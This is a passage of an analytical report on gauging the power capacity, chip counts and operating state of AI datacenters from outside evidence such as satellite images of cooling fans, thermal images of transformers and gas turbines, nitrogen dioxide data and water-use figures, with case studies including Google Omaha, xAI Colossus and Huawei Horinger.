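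Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, which is enough to follow land clearing and roofing. Identifying the equipment requires commercial images with pixels of 50 cm or less, and counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of about 30 cm.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wet cooling tower | Rectangular blocks with a few large fans | Some dry units look similar |
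| Air-cooled chiller | Long boxes with a grid of small fans, 24 on each at Stargate Abilene | Fans blur together in coarser images |
| Air-cooled condenser | Rows of fans over closed coils | Easy to mistake for a cooling tower |
| Water-cooled chiller | Usually indoors | Analysts have to measure the cooling towers it feeds |

### From fans to megawatts

The size and number of the fans largely determine how much air a unit can move, and so how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers have separate formulas. Two further steps convert the result to electrical power:

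IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE because some of the site's electricity, such as the power for outdoor fans, never heats the computer halls.

Peak PUE is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity, while ordinary PUE is the same ratio for energy used over a period such as a year. Peak PUE is usually a little higher because cooling takes more electricity on hot days. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run the largest cloud services) and 1.4 for everyone else. It cites an industry survey in which large datacenters averaged an ordinary PUE of 1.44, and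 Google's 2025 average of 1.09.

Suppose the regression gives a site 100 MW of cooling capacity and the overhead is 1.1. The IT power is then 91 MW. The total is 109 MW with the default for hyperscaler-owned sites and 127 MW with the default for other sites, a difference of a sixth.

A larger uncertainty is how the owner runs the equipment. According to Epoch AI, the specifications allow a unit's real capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the predicted value, depending on its operating temperatures and flows. For example, air that leaves a wet tower at 30 °C instead of 25 °C can carry away about 60% more heat, so an operator who accepts warmer water gets more cooling from the same fans.

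### Testing the model at Google Omaha

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives it 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which Epoch AI converts with two industry standards. Every 3 gallons a minute count as one "cooling tower ton," and one such ton is 4,396 watts:

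144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. But the permit gives a flow of water, and the conversion to heat assumes that the water cools by about 5.6 °C in the tower. The same flow would carry away about 150 MW if it cooled by 4 °C and 300 MW if it cooled by 8 °C. The agreement therefore shows that the model reproduces the towers' nominal rating, which may differ from the heat they could remove in practice.

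The gas-fired power plant whose plumes researchers measured with eight cameras offers a rough outside comparison. Its tower released about 0.4 MW per square meter of fan opening, while the model implies 0.63 at Omaha. Some of the difference is expected because the gas plant's figure was its actual heat output when measured and Omaha's is a maximum.

The permit also provides no check on the conversion from cooling capacity to IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power in that building. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each of the site's three finished buildings and does not explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for chips that use more power.

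Epoch AI obtained a cooling capacity from documents in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, so a prediction of 100 MW corresponded to a reference value between about 85 and 130 MW.

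These results may overstate the model's accuracy at a new site. Epoch AI notes that the largest error was originally higher, and that it then tuned the model, partly on the reference data. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than it fits other data. After further analysis, Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of 71 to 140 MW.

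### Misidentified and invisible cooling

The model's worst known error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water. Epoch AI projects that the entire Fairwater campus will have 2.263 GW of IT power when Microsoft finishes it in 2028.

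Evaporation explains an error this large. By Zhang and von Hippel's figures, a wet tower's fan can remove almost four times as much heat as a dry unit's fan with the same airflow. Dividing 1.5 GW by that ratio gives about 400 MW, though this is a rough figure because fan speeds and temperatures differ.

An analyst who mistook wet towers for dry units would estimate perhaps a quarter of the true capacity. This mistake would be harder to catch than the opposite one, because the low estimate might seem plausible for an ordinary datacenter.

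The cooling model does not work on standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI excludes these buildings from the model, so it has to estimate their capacity from other evidence, such as chip numbers or company statements. It expects this building design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

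### Combining several sources

Epoch AI tries to check each cooling estimate against other evidence. American air quality rules usually require permits for diesel generators, and the applications often list the number and power of the generators. Owners often install enough backup power for the whole site at its peak, but they sometimes install far less, especially at the largest AI datacenters. Permits also describe plans, which may change.

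Company statements can be too optimistic. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete at the datacenter it was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists examined a satellite image from earlier that month and found that the foundations were unfinished.

For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some came from direct reports of the site's power capacity and others from Epoch AI's own models of cooling and chips. It chose 147 MW, the figure it judged most trustworthy and consistent, rather than averaging the six.

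Eight buildings at 147 MW each would use about 1.18 GW, close to the 1.2 GW that the developer, Crusoe, planned for the campus. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI used Crusoe's own reports in studying the site. The spread among the six estimates is more informative, with the highest 37% above the lowest even at one of the best-documented AI sites in the world.

At Colossus, the xAI datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee, a substation gave a tighter capacity estimate than the cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists reports cooling-based estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. Because the local utility had already said that one new substation would supply 150 MW, a third substation of about the same size nearby, which appeared later in satellite images, suggested another 150 MW. The utility's announcements matched this. The report's author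 had contributed to Epoch AI's project, so this comparison is not an independent test of the cooling model.

### From power to chips

The amount of computing a site can do depends on how many chips it has and of what type, neither of which is visible from above. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz gave this as a reason to doubt that satellite images are much use for tracking computing power. Epoch AI's answer is to combine the power estimate with information about who bought which chips:

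number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the parts of a server other than its AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's standard 72-chip rack, the product of the two is about 1.74. If each chip uses 1,200 watts, a site needs about 2.1 kW of IT power per chip, so 100 MW of IT power can run about 48,000 chips.

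When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, the same formula can be used in reverse to estimate IT power. Epoch AI considers this estimate more trustworthy than one from cooling equipment, but chip counts are harder to obtain.

When a datacenter's chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. This could become circular, because some ownership estimates, such as those for xAI, come from Epoch AI's own study of the company's datacenters. Epoch AI says it excludes those estimates from the calculation.

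Epoch AI expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in training. The result depends heavily on the type of chip. At Omaha, Epoch AI estimates that each of the three finished buildings has 79 MW of IT power. But it puts the first building, which opened in 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which it estimates opened in June 2026, at 111,000, because it assumes Google installed newer chips there.

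Epoch AI also uses chip sales to estimate how much of the world's AI computing its database covers. In November 2025 the database had 13 American sites with about 15% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites for September 2026, and by November 6 it was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because both the sites' computing and the world total are estimates. Much of the remainder is probably in datacenters that are smaller than 100 MW or older, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Some could also be in large sites that nobody has noticed.

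### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Most of these checks depend on American permits and disclosures. Epoch AI had much less evidence when it studied a campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *Huawei Horinger* lists company disclosures among its evidence but no regulatory filings like those Epoch AI had for Omaha.

Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded the northern zone because it had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so its buildings were unlikely to house powerful AI chips, which need much denser cooling. The cooling equipment helped them identify the kind of computing the buildings were for as well as the amount. It cannot show what the chips are used for, and Cottier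 and Bye think the campus serves many users and purposes.

The model gave 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings with dense cooling in the southern and western zones. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article about the research, Epoch AI compared this with 304 MW from the electrical substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. Both are within a factor of 1.4 of the cooling estimate. Xataka does not specify whether these two figures are for IT power or total power. If the substation's 304 MW is total power, a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would leave 217 to 253 MW for computing.

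Epoch AI's page on the site gives lower figures of 170 MW for the three buildings it considers operational and 216 MW once the fourth opens. The difference seems to come from empty racks. Epoch AI says it multiplies each building's capacity by the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district, which is about 76%, and 216 MW is about 76% of 286 MW. This correction could be wrong for Huawei, whose buildings may be fuller or emptier than their neighbors, and counting cooling towers cannot show how many racks are in use.

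Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assumed a four-month lag before installation, to estimate that the three operational buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that the campus would have used about 11% of all 910C chips available by August 2026. This share makes the estimate believable, but the check relies on the same sales figures as the estimate.

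Even the top of that interval is far below the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Tennessee, which is about 14 times Horinger's estimated computing capacity. The study's estimate for Horinger is therefore good enough to compare the two sites, even though it could be off by a factor of two.

### Capacity, load and the comparison with reactors

These estimates measure a site's capacity rather than its current power use. Epoch AI's "current IT power," for example, is the power that the computing equipment in a site's operational buildings could use. A building has the same number of fans whether its chips are busy, idle or not yet installed. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical satellite images better suited to tracking construction than activity, because little changes on the outside once a building is finished. Analysts need other evidence to tell whether a site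 is running, such as signs that its fans are turning.

Zhang and von Hippel used similar reasoning when they judged the Khushab reactor's power from the size of its cooling tower. An owner has to build enough cooling for full power and has little reason to build several times more. At Omaha's 15 MW per fan, cooling Khushab's estimated 40 to 70 MWt would take three to five fans.

Estimating a reactor's capacity this way is harder. Most datacenter cooling units are catalog products with published ratings, but analysts have few specifications for secret reactors to calibrate a formula with. Natural-draft towers have no fans to count, so an analyst would have to use the tower's dimensions instead. Counting only cooling towers would also miss river-cooled reactors, such as the older one at Yongbyon, much as the cooling model misses standard AWS buildings.

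Errors in a capacity estimate carry through to estimates of what the facility could produce. Albright's formula gives 13 kg of plutonium a year for a reactor like Yongbyon's older one with an estimated power of 50 MWt, running 80% of the time. If the power estimate were off by up to a factor of 1.4 either way, the reactor would produce between about 9 and 18 kg a year.

A datacenter's output can also change while its cooling stays the same. Datacenter owners can replace chips within a few years, whereas a reactor's maximum power and plutonium yield depend mostly on the design of its core, which operators cannot easily replace. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Omaha, Google could nearly triple the first building's computing capacity by installing the third building's chips, without adding any fans.

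## Telling a running datacenter from an idle one

A finished datacenter can be unpowered, powered but idle, partly loaded or fully loaded. To tell these states apart, an outsider needs a sign that changes with electricity use, such as a spinning fan, a hot transformer or a running generator.

### How much heat an idle datacenter gives off

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports the power use of Nvidia H100 chips in Kestrel, an American government supercomputer. Idle chips drew an average of 72.5 watts each, about a tenth of the roughly 695 watts per chip drawn during a demanding benchmark that solves large systems of equations.

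The gap between idle and running power is smaller for a whole server than for its AI chips alone, because the server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment keep drawing power. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 2 to 3 kilowatts for an idle H100 server. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so an idle one would draw about 20 to 30% of its maximum. The eight chips would account for only 0.6 kilowatts of the idle draw.

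By this estimate, a datacenter with 100 MW of IT power would still draw 20 to 30 MW with every server on but idle. That is about as much heat as Yongbyon's older reactor gives off at full power. A reactor's heat fades after a shutdown, but an idle datacenter may give off a quarter of its maximum for as long as it stays on. A large idle site could therefore easily look like a smaller busy one from outside.

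### Spinning fans

In some satellite images, spinning fans have patches of false color, probably because of the way the satellite's camera records color. Most high-resolution satellites scan the ground with several rows of detectors, one for each color, and each row passes over the same spot a fraction of a second after the previous one. Software then overlays the records. Anything that stayed still lines up and has its normal color, but a moving fan blade is in one place in the green record and another in the red, so the combined image has colored patches where the blades were. Moving cars get colored edges for the same reason.

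If a fan with five blades turns 900 times a minute and the camera records red 20 milliseconds after green, the fan turns 108 degrees between the two records. That is one and a half times the 72 degrees between blades, so the blades move to where the gaps were and the color patches are strong. At 600 turns a minute, the fan would turn exactly 72 degrees, so each blade would land where the next one had been and the fan would look still. Some spinning fans will therefore have no color patches, and the share of fans that do have them is only a lower bound on the share that are turning.

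The sign should work best for big fans, like the 5.5-meter ones at Google's Omaha site. The color pixels in commercial images are usually about four times as wide as the gray ones that supply the fine detail, so an image sold at 30 cm resolution has color pixels about 1.2 meters wide. A small chiller fan can fit inside one of these pixels. Its blades then cover the same fraction of the pixel no matter how far they have turned, so little color appears.

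Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* uses the image artifacts produced by spinning fans to judge whether a Meta site in Utah is running. A satellite image shows these artifacts on many of the cooling fans, and cars parked at the building entrances. Epoch AI calls this strong evidence that Buildings 1 and 2 are operating. It lists the site's IT capacity as 133 MW, but the fans would also spin at much lower loads. The cars add little, since the Federation of American Scientists points out that vehicles at a finished datacenter only suggest that staff are there.

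At Meta's Huntsville site in Alabama, only a few of Building 1's fans show the artifacts that indicate motion. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* lists the site at 0 MW and notes construction equipment and unfinished land around Building 2. The fans could be running for a test. Engineers usually test the cooling system before the chips arrive, using portable electric heaters in place of servers, and the fans may spin for weeks during this period. Analysts studying Yongbyon had a similar problem with cooling water, which could come from a running reactor or from a pump test.

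Wind can turn an unpowered fan unless a brake or damper stops it. If an image's color bands are slightly misaligned, every sharp edge gets a colored fringe, including the edges of fans that aren't moving. An analyst can check for misalignment by looking for fringes on something known to be stationary, such as a row of backup generators.

Fans can't be used to tell whether a standard Amazon Web Services building is running, because none are visible from above. For some sites, Epoch AI also uses video and thermal images from drones to find out when a datacenter started operating.

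### Hot chillers and transformers

Thermal images with small pixels can show which pieces of outdoor equipment are warm. The best-known one of a datacenter shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The satellite HotSat-1 took it with 3.5-meter pixels, and SatVu released it in December 2025. According to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the image probably dates from 2023, because the satellite failed in December of that year. SatVu did not name the mine, but Riot Platforms owns one in Rockdale that can use 700 MW.

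SatVu said that heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant, but this is the company's own interpretation. Equipment that looks cold may be a spare, or the owner may have switched off part of the mine for a few hours, as Riot has often done when Texas power prices were high. Unlike an AI site, a Bitcoin mine runs simple calculations that the owner can easily stop and restart, so its load can change quickly.

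SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images can reveal when a datacenter goes live, often days or weeks before a public announcement, and whether the heat it gives off matches the capacity its owner claims. The article is aimed at investors and offers no metered data to support these claims. It also advertises monitoring around the clock, "regardless of weather," although clouds block thermal infrared. SatVu had no working satellite when it published the article in January 2026, because HotSat-2 had not yet launched.

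The physics supports SatVu's simpler claim that a working chiller looks hot. Air-cooled equipment at datacenters blows out air 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) warmer than the air around it, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). The coils and housings that this air passes through should also be warmer than the surrounding air, by several times the 2 °C that HotSat-1 could detect.

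A chiller's temperature is a much weaker indicator of how hard it is working. The air removes heat in proportion to the product of its flow and its temperature rise. If the load halves and the operator halves the airflow, the air comes out just as warm, and the chiller looks the same in a thermal image.

Transformers may be a better guide to load, because their heat depends directly on the current. A transformer's iron core gives off a nearly constant amount of heat whenever the transformer is connected, and its copper windings give off an amount that grows with the square of the current:

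heat = core loss + winding loss at full load × (load ÷ full load)²

Suppose a transformer's windings lose five times as much power as its core at full load. Its total heat output is then 6 times the core loss at full load, 2.25 times at half load and about 1.3 times at quarter load. An idle site might draw roughly a quarter of full load. If the transformer's surface is 40 °C warmer than the air at full load, it would be about 15 °C warmer at half load and 9 °C warmer when the site is idle. A sensor that can detect a 2 °C difference could in principle distinguish these cases.

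A large transformer fills only a few 3.5-meter pixels, and the pixels along its edges include some of the surrounding gravel. Its temperature also depends on sunlight and on the load earlier in the day, because it takes hours to heat up or cool down. The largest difficulty is that owners often install twice as many transformers as they need and share the load among them, so each would be at half load when the site is full. As with reactor plumes, an analyst would need images from days when the site's power use was known for comparison.

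### Warm ground in coarse satellite images

Free satellite images are much coarser, but they cover every datacenter in the world and go back decades. Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway used Landsat 8 to study the QTS Atlanta 1 datacenter in Georgia for a poster for HAQAST, a NASA team that applies satellite data to health and air quality. In thermal images from January to June 2022, the site was visibly warmer than the buildings around it, which they considered helpful for understanding its waste heat. But the images do not separate waste heat from the heat of sunlight on a very large roof, and they did not compare them with images from when the datacenter was off.

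A much larger study drew wide press coverage in 2026. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used temperatures from NASA's MODIS instruments, on a grid of 500 meters, for 2004 to 2024. They started with more than 11,000 datacenters and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. For each one they calculated

rise = temperature in a given month − average temperature over the previous k months

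after removing the effects of the seasons. In the month when operations started, the rise averaged about 2 °C, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. They reported a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away, and some warming out to 10 km.

The formula compares each place only with its own past. It would give a similar result for a new warehouse, because roofs and parking lots get hotter in the sun than the fields they replace. Andy Masley, a blogger who often disputes claims about the environmental harm of AI, estimated this effect by assuming that roofs and pavement are 20 °C warmer than grass on a sunny day. Covering 25,000 of the 250,000 square meters in a MODIS pixel would then raise its average temperature by 2 °C, the same as the study's average, without any heat from computers. Covering 112,500 square meters would give the study's maximum of 9 °C.

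Masley also checked whether waste heat could explain the 1.5 °C of warming that the study reported. Warm ground loses at least 10 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, so keeping it 1.5 °C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square meter. If all the heat from a 100 MW datacenter went into the ground within 1.6 km, it would supply only about 12.5 watts per square meter. He thinks that only 2 to 5% of the heat would reach the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

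The sites in the study were mostly much smaller than 100 MW. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge 2026) puts the typical size at 10 to 20 MW. By Masley's method, it would take about 640 MW to keep everything within 4.5 km warmer by 1 °C, at least thirty times what such a site gives off. Judge reaches the same conclusion as Masley. He works for the Uptime Institute, which sells certification to datacenter owners, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on either man's interests.

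The temperature jumped in the month when operations began and then stayed level, which remains unexplained. Waste heat would rise gradually, since owners fill their halls with servers over months or years. Warming from new roofs and pavement should appear before the opening, and Masley admits that he cannot account for the jump. Marinoni and colleagues got nearly the same average warming with a 12-month baseline (2.03 °C) as with a 10-year one (2.12 °C). If construction had caused the warming, some of it should have raised the 12-month baseline and reduced the jump. Unreliable opening dates could be the cause, but errors in the dates would normally blur a jump. A fault in the data processing is another possibility.

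In 2026, students and faculty at Virginia Tech made a better comparison by measuring the change in surface temperature close to datacenters and subtracting the change in rings farther away. This removes the effects of weather and regional warming. They found an increase of about 0.35 °C, roughly a sixth of the figure from Marinoni and colleagues. Their method still counts the datacenter's own roof and pavement as part of the warming.

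Ground measurements in Phoenix come closer to isolating the waste heat. David Sailor of Arizona State University and two colleagues studied air temperature around datacenters there. *Data Centers Warm Up Neighborhoods* (Moralez, 2026) reports that the air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and 2.2 °C warmer at most. Gizmodo's *Data centers can make neighborhoods up to 4 degrees hotter, study finds* reports that the researchers attributed the warming to the datacenters because it followed the wind direction at several sites, on different dates and in different weather. Warming from other buildings would not follow the wind around one site, although sun on the datacenter's own roof could still contribute to the warming.

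A satellite study could remove most of the roof's effect by using nighttime images, or by comparing a finished building before and after its owner turned the computers on. MODIS and ECOSTRESS collect thermal data at night. Comparing finished datacenters with warehouses of the same size would also help. Until someone makes such comparisons, a warm patch in a coarse image is evidence of a large building but gives little indication of whether its computers are running.

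### Gas turbines beside the datacenter

Some AI companies generate their own electricity because a grid connection can take years. Their gas turbines release exhaust at around 500 °C, so the turbines are far easier to see in thermal images than chillers.

In 2025, thermal images provided a check on how many turbines were running at xAI's Colossus datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee. Local officials said only 15 were, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the turbines. The group's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reports 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of 422 MW, in aerial photographs that the group commissioned. Thermal images from an April flight then showed heat coming from 33 of the 35, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. Metal stays warm for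 hours, so a few of these turbines could have stopped shortly before the flight, but at least 18 would have had to do so for only 15 to be running.

Reporters also used a drone to see which turbines were running at Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had parked 27 of them to power its second datacenter, Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 were running in late January 2026. Evan Simon, who flew the drone, told Gillies in *Inside the reporting* that the hot stacks looked like giant burning candles. He had three experts check the images, including a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, and they settled on "at least 15." Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of the turbines since November, which is compatible with the drone count because a turbine that ran in December could be off on the day of the flight.

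A hot turbine is generating electricity, but its heat doesn't show how much or what the electricity is for. The 33 hot turbines at Memphis would have produced about 400 MW at full power, more than the 300 MW published for the whole site, so some were probably running well below capacity. The electricity could have gone to cooling or to the site's batteries. Even if it all went to the servers, they might have been idle.

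The turbines' heat also makes the computers' heat harder to distinguish. A simple gas turbine turns perhaps 35 to 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity. For every megawatt that reaches the servers, it releases 1.5 to 1.9 MW of heat directly, so most of the heat from a self-powered site comes from its power plant.

Cold turbines can be just as misleading. According to the Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, xAI began drawing 150 MW from the grid through a new substation and no longer needed all its turbines. About half of those operating were to stay until a second substation was ready. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 2025. xAI had only changed its source of power, but anyone judging the site by its turbines alone would have thought that its computing had shrunk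 by two thirds in six months.

Burning gas also produces nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that some satellites can measure from the sunlight it absorbs. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used such measurements to track the Southaven turbines as their capacity grew from under 0.7 GW in March 2026 to about 1.8 GW in July. For each month, they took the amount of nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the amount in similar areas 10 to 20 km away. They then compared the difference with earlier years.

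From April to July 2026, the excess was higher than in the two previous years by about half the usual amount over the site. The increase was the most unusual among 656 urban locations in the United States. It followed the wind and grew as xAI added turbines. Neither construction nor two nearby power plants could explain it. Construction at the site in 2025, before the turbines arrived, had caused no detectable change, and the same method found none at a large datacenter under construction in Louisiana.

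This is the best evidence of operation for any AI datacenter's power supply, because the researchers tested the obvious alternative explanations, but it is a poor measure of load. Each additional 100 MW of turbines without catalytic filters was associated with an increase of 0.16 units, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.26. The April–July increase of 1.10 units therefore implies about 690 MW of unfiltered turbines, but the range runs from about 420 MW to 2,200 MW. The researchers estimate that filtered turbines emit about a tenth as much nitrogen oxide for the same electricity, so an operator who fitted filters to every turbine would nearly erase the signal without using any less power.

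The same paper's emission estimates give a rough idea of the actual output. Turbines without filters made about 78% of the electricity and 98% of the 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, at 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour:

216 × 0.98 ÷ 0.46 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 590 MW

Installed capacity in those months was between 1.0 and 1.8 GW, so the fleet was running at about a third to three fifths of capacity. This estimate applies operating data from June to the whole period, but it shows that load can be far below capacity even at a clearly busy site.

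### Why load is harder to read than on or off

Cooling equipment responds to the weather as well as to the computers. Suppose a site's cooling units blow out air at 45 °C. Each cubic meter of air can warm by 30 °C on a 15 °C day, but by only 10 °C on a 35 °C day. By the airflow formula, removing 100 MW of heat takes about 2,800 cubic meters of air a second on the cool day and 8,300 on the hot one. A site at a third of that load on the hot day would need as much air as the busy site on the cool day, and its fans might look just as active.

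Real systems also vary the temperature of the outgoing air, so the difference is usually smaller, but in the same direction. An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing images taken at the same hour on days with similar temperatures. Most satellites pass at a fixed time of day, which makes this easier, but their images then don't show changes in load overnight.

Free cooling makes winter thermal images harder to interpret because, with the compressors off, the same heat leaves the site through cooler surfaces. So a busy datacenter in January could look colder, relative to its surroundings, than an idle one in July.

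Spare equipment causes another kind of error. Owners install extra chillers in case some break down, and they often rotate the spares to spread the wear. Two images a week apart could show different chillers running even though the load had not changed. The number of warm chillers indicates the load only if the operator turns units on and off to match it. Many operators instead slow all their units down, as they do with cooling towers, because the power a fan needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed, using about a quarter of the electricity.

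Different buildings on one campus can also be in different states. At Huntsville, one building had a few moving fans while work continued on the land around another. A campus at half load might have half its buildings full and the rest empty, or all of them running at half load. A high-resolution thermal image could probably distinguish these cases, because the cooling equipment beside an empty building would be cold. Such differences between buildings are easier to see than a gradual change in load across the whole site.

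An operator could make an idle site look busy by running useless computations, but would have to pay for the electricity. Disguising a busy site is harder because the heat has to leave somewhere, though louvers or screens could hide the fans' movement from above.

The table shows how each sign would look in the four states. Cells marked "E" rest on measurement or observation, and those marked "R" rest on reasoning. Most of the observations come from sites whose load outsiders didn't know, so there is the least evidence in the columns for idle, partly loaded and fully loaded sites.

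| Sign | Unpowered | Powered but idle | Partly loaded | Fully loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of each H100 chip | 0 W (R) | 72.5 W (E) | In between (R) | About 695 W (E) |
| Colored artifacts on fans | None, or a few during tests, as at Huntsville (E) | On some fans (R) | On many fans, as perhaps at Eagle Mountain (R) | On many fans, most of all in hot weather (R) |
| Chillers in thermal images with 3.5 m pixels | As warm as other metal nearby (R) | Some warm (R) | Some or most warm (R) | Most warm (R) |
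| Transformers in the same images | At air temperature if disconnected (R) | Slightly warm (R) | Warm (R) | Hot, unless spares share the load (R) |
| Daytime surface temperature in coarse images | Warmer than fields because of the sun (R) | Almost the same (R) | Almost the same (R) | Slightly warmer at the largest sites (R) |
| Exhaust of on-site gas turbines | Usually cold (R) | Hot, or cold if the grid supplies the site (R) | Hot at Memphis and Southaven, at an unknown computing load (E) | Hot, or cold if the grid supplies the site (R) |
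| Nitrogen dioxide near unfiltered turbines | No increase during construction (E) | Small increase (R) | Increase that grew with the Southaven turbines, at an unknown computing load (E) | Larger increase (R) |

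## What water use reveals about a datacenter

A water meter records exactly how much water a datacenter uses each month, while satellite images of fans or chillers cannot provide an exact quantity. If the datacenter cools itself by evaporation, its water use depends partly on how much heat its computers give off. Journalists used this link in 2023 when they reported how much water Microsoft's datacenters in West Des Moines, Iowa, had used while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there.

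### From liters to megawatts

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in. Consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not come back, and discharge is the part the site returns, usually to a sewer. The *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that Microsoft as a whole withdrew 13.3 million cubic meters in the year to June 2025, consumed 8.2 million and discharged 5.1 million. A water bill normally shows withdrawal, but nearly all the cooling comes from the water that evaporates.

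Evaporating water leaves its dissolved salts behind, and the remaining water becomes saltier until it corrodes the equipment or coats it with scale. Operators must therefore drain some of it, called blowdown, and add fresh water. If they let the water become C times as salty as the supply, blowdown has to be 1/C of the withdrawal to remove salt as fast as it enters, and the other 1 − 1/C evaporates. In Iowa, according to Microsoft (2025), water passes through the cooling system two to five times before the remainder goes to the wastewater plant. If that means C is between 2 and 5, then 50 to 80% of the water evaporates.

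With blowdown added, the earlier evaporation formula becomes

water withdrawn (kg) = (f × Q × t ÷ L) × C ÷ (C − 1)

Q is the site's heat in watts, t is how many seconds the cooling system uses water, and L is 2.4 million joules per kilogram. The share of the heat that evaporation removes, f, depends on the cooling system. For a wet tower, f is about three quarters or more. For direct evaporative cooling, f is the temperature drop at the wet pads divided by the temperature rise across the computers. If the pads cool the air from 33 °C to 27 °C and the computers then warm it by 12 °C, f is 0.5.

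A kilowatt-hour of electricity becomes 3.6 million joules of heat, enough to evaporate 1.5 liters of water. A datacenter's electricity use therefore limits how much water it can evaporate, which helps catch reporting errors. Techzine's *Data center for Microsoft consumes up to 420M liters of industrial water* describes a planned site in Amsterdam that would use 807 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 92 MW. The article gives the site's water use as 420 million liters a week in one place and 420 million liters a year in another. Evaporating that much in a week would take about 1,700 MW of heat, so only the annual figure is possible.

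Even the annual figure of 420 million liters looks like an upper limit. Techzine expects the site to use water for 1,000 to 1,500 hours a year. With an f of 1, evaporation would take 140 to 210 million liters, so the site would need 420 million only if it drained at least half the water it took in.

Published figures for datacenter water use may include water that power stations evaporate while generating the datacenter's electricity. The Alliance for Water Efficiency (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100 MW American site consumes about 528,000 gallons (2,000 cubic meters) a day on average. Over 60% of that is indirect, so less than 800 cubic meters is used on site, which could remove at most about 22 MW of heat by evaporating.

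### July 2022 in West Des Moines

*A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, Associated Press, 2023) cites a figure from the local utility, West Des Moines Water Works, that Microsoft's datacenters there took about 11.5 million gallons (43,500 cubic meters) of water in July 2022. This was about 6% of the district's water use. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 the following month.

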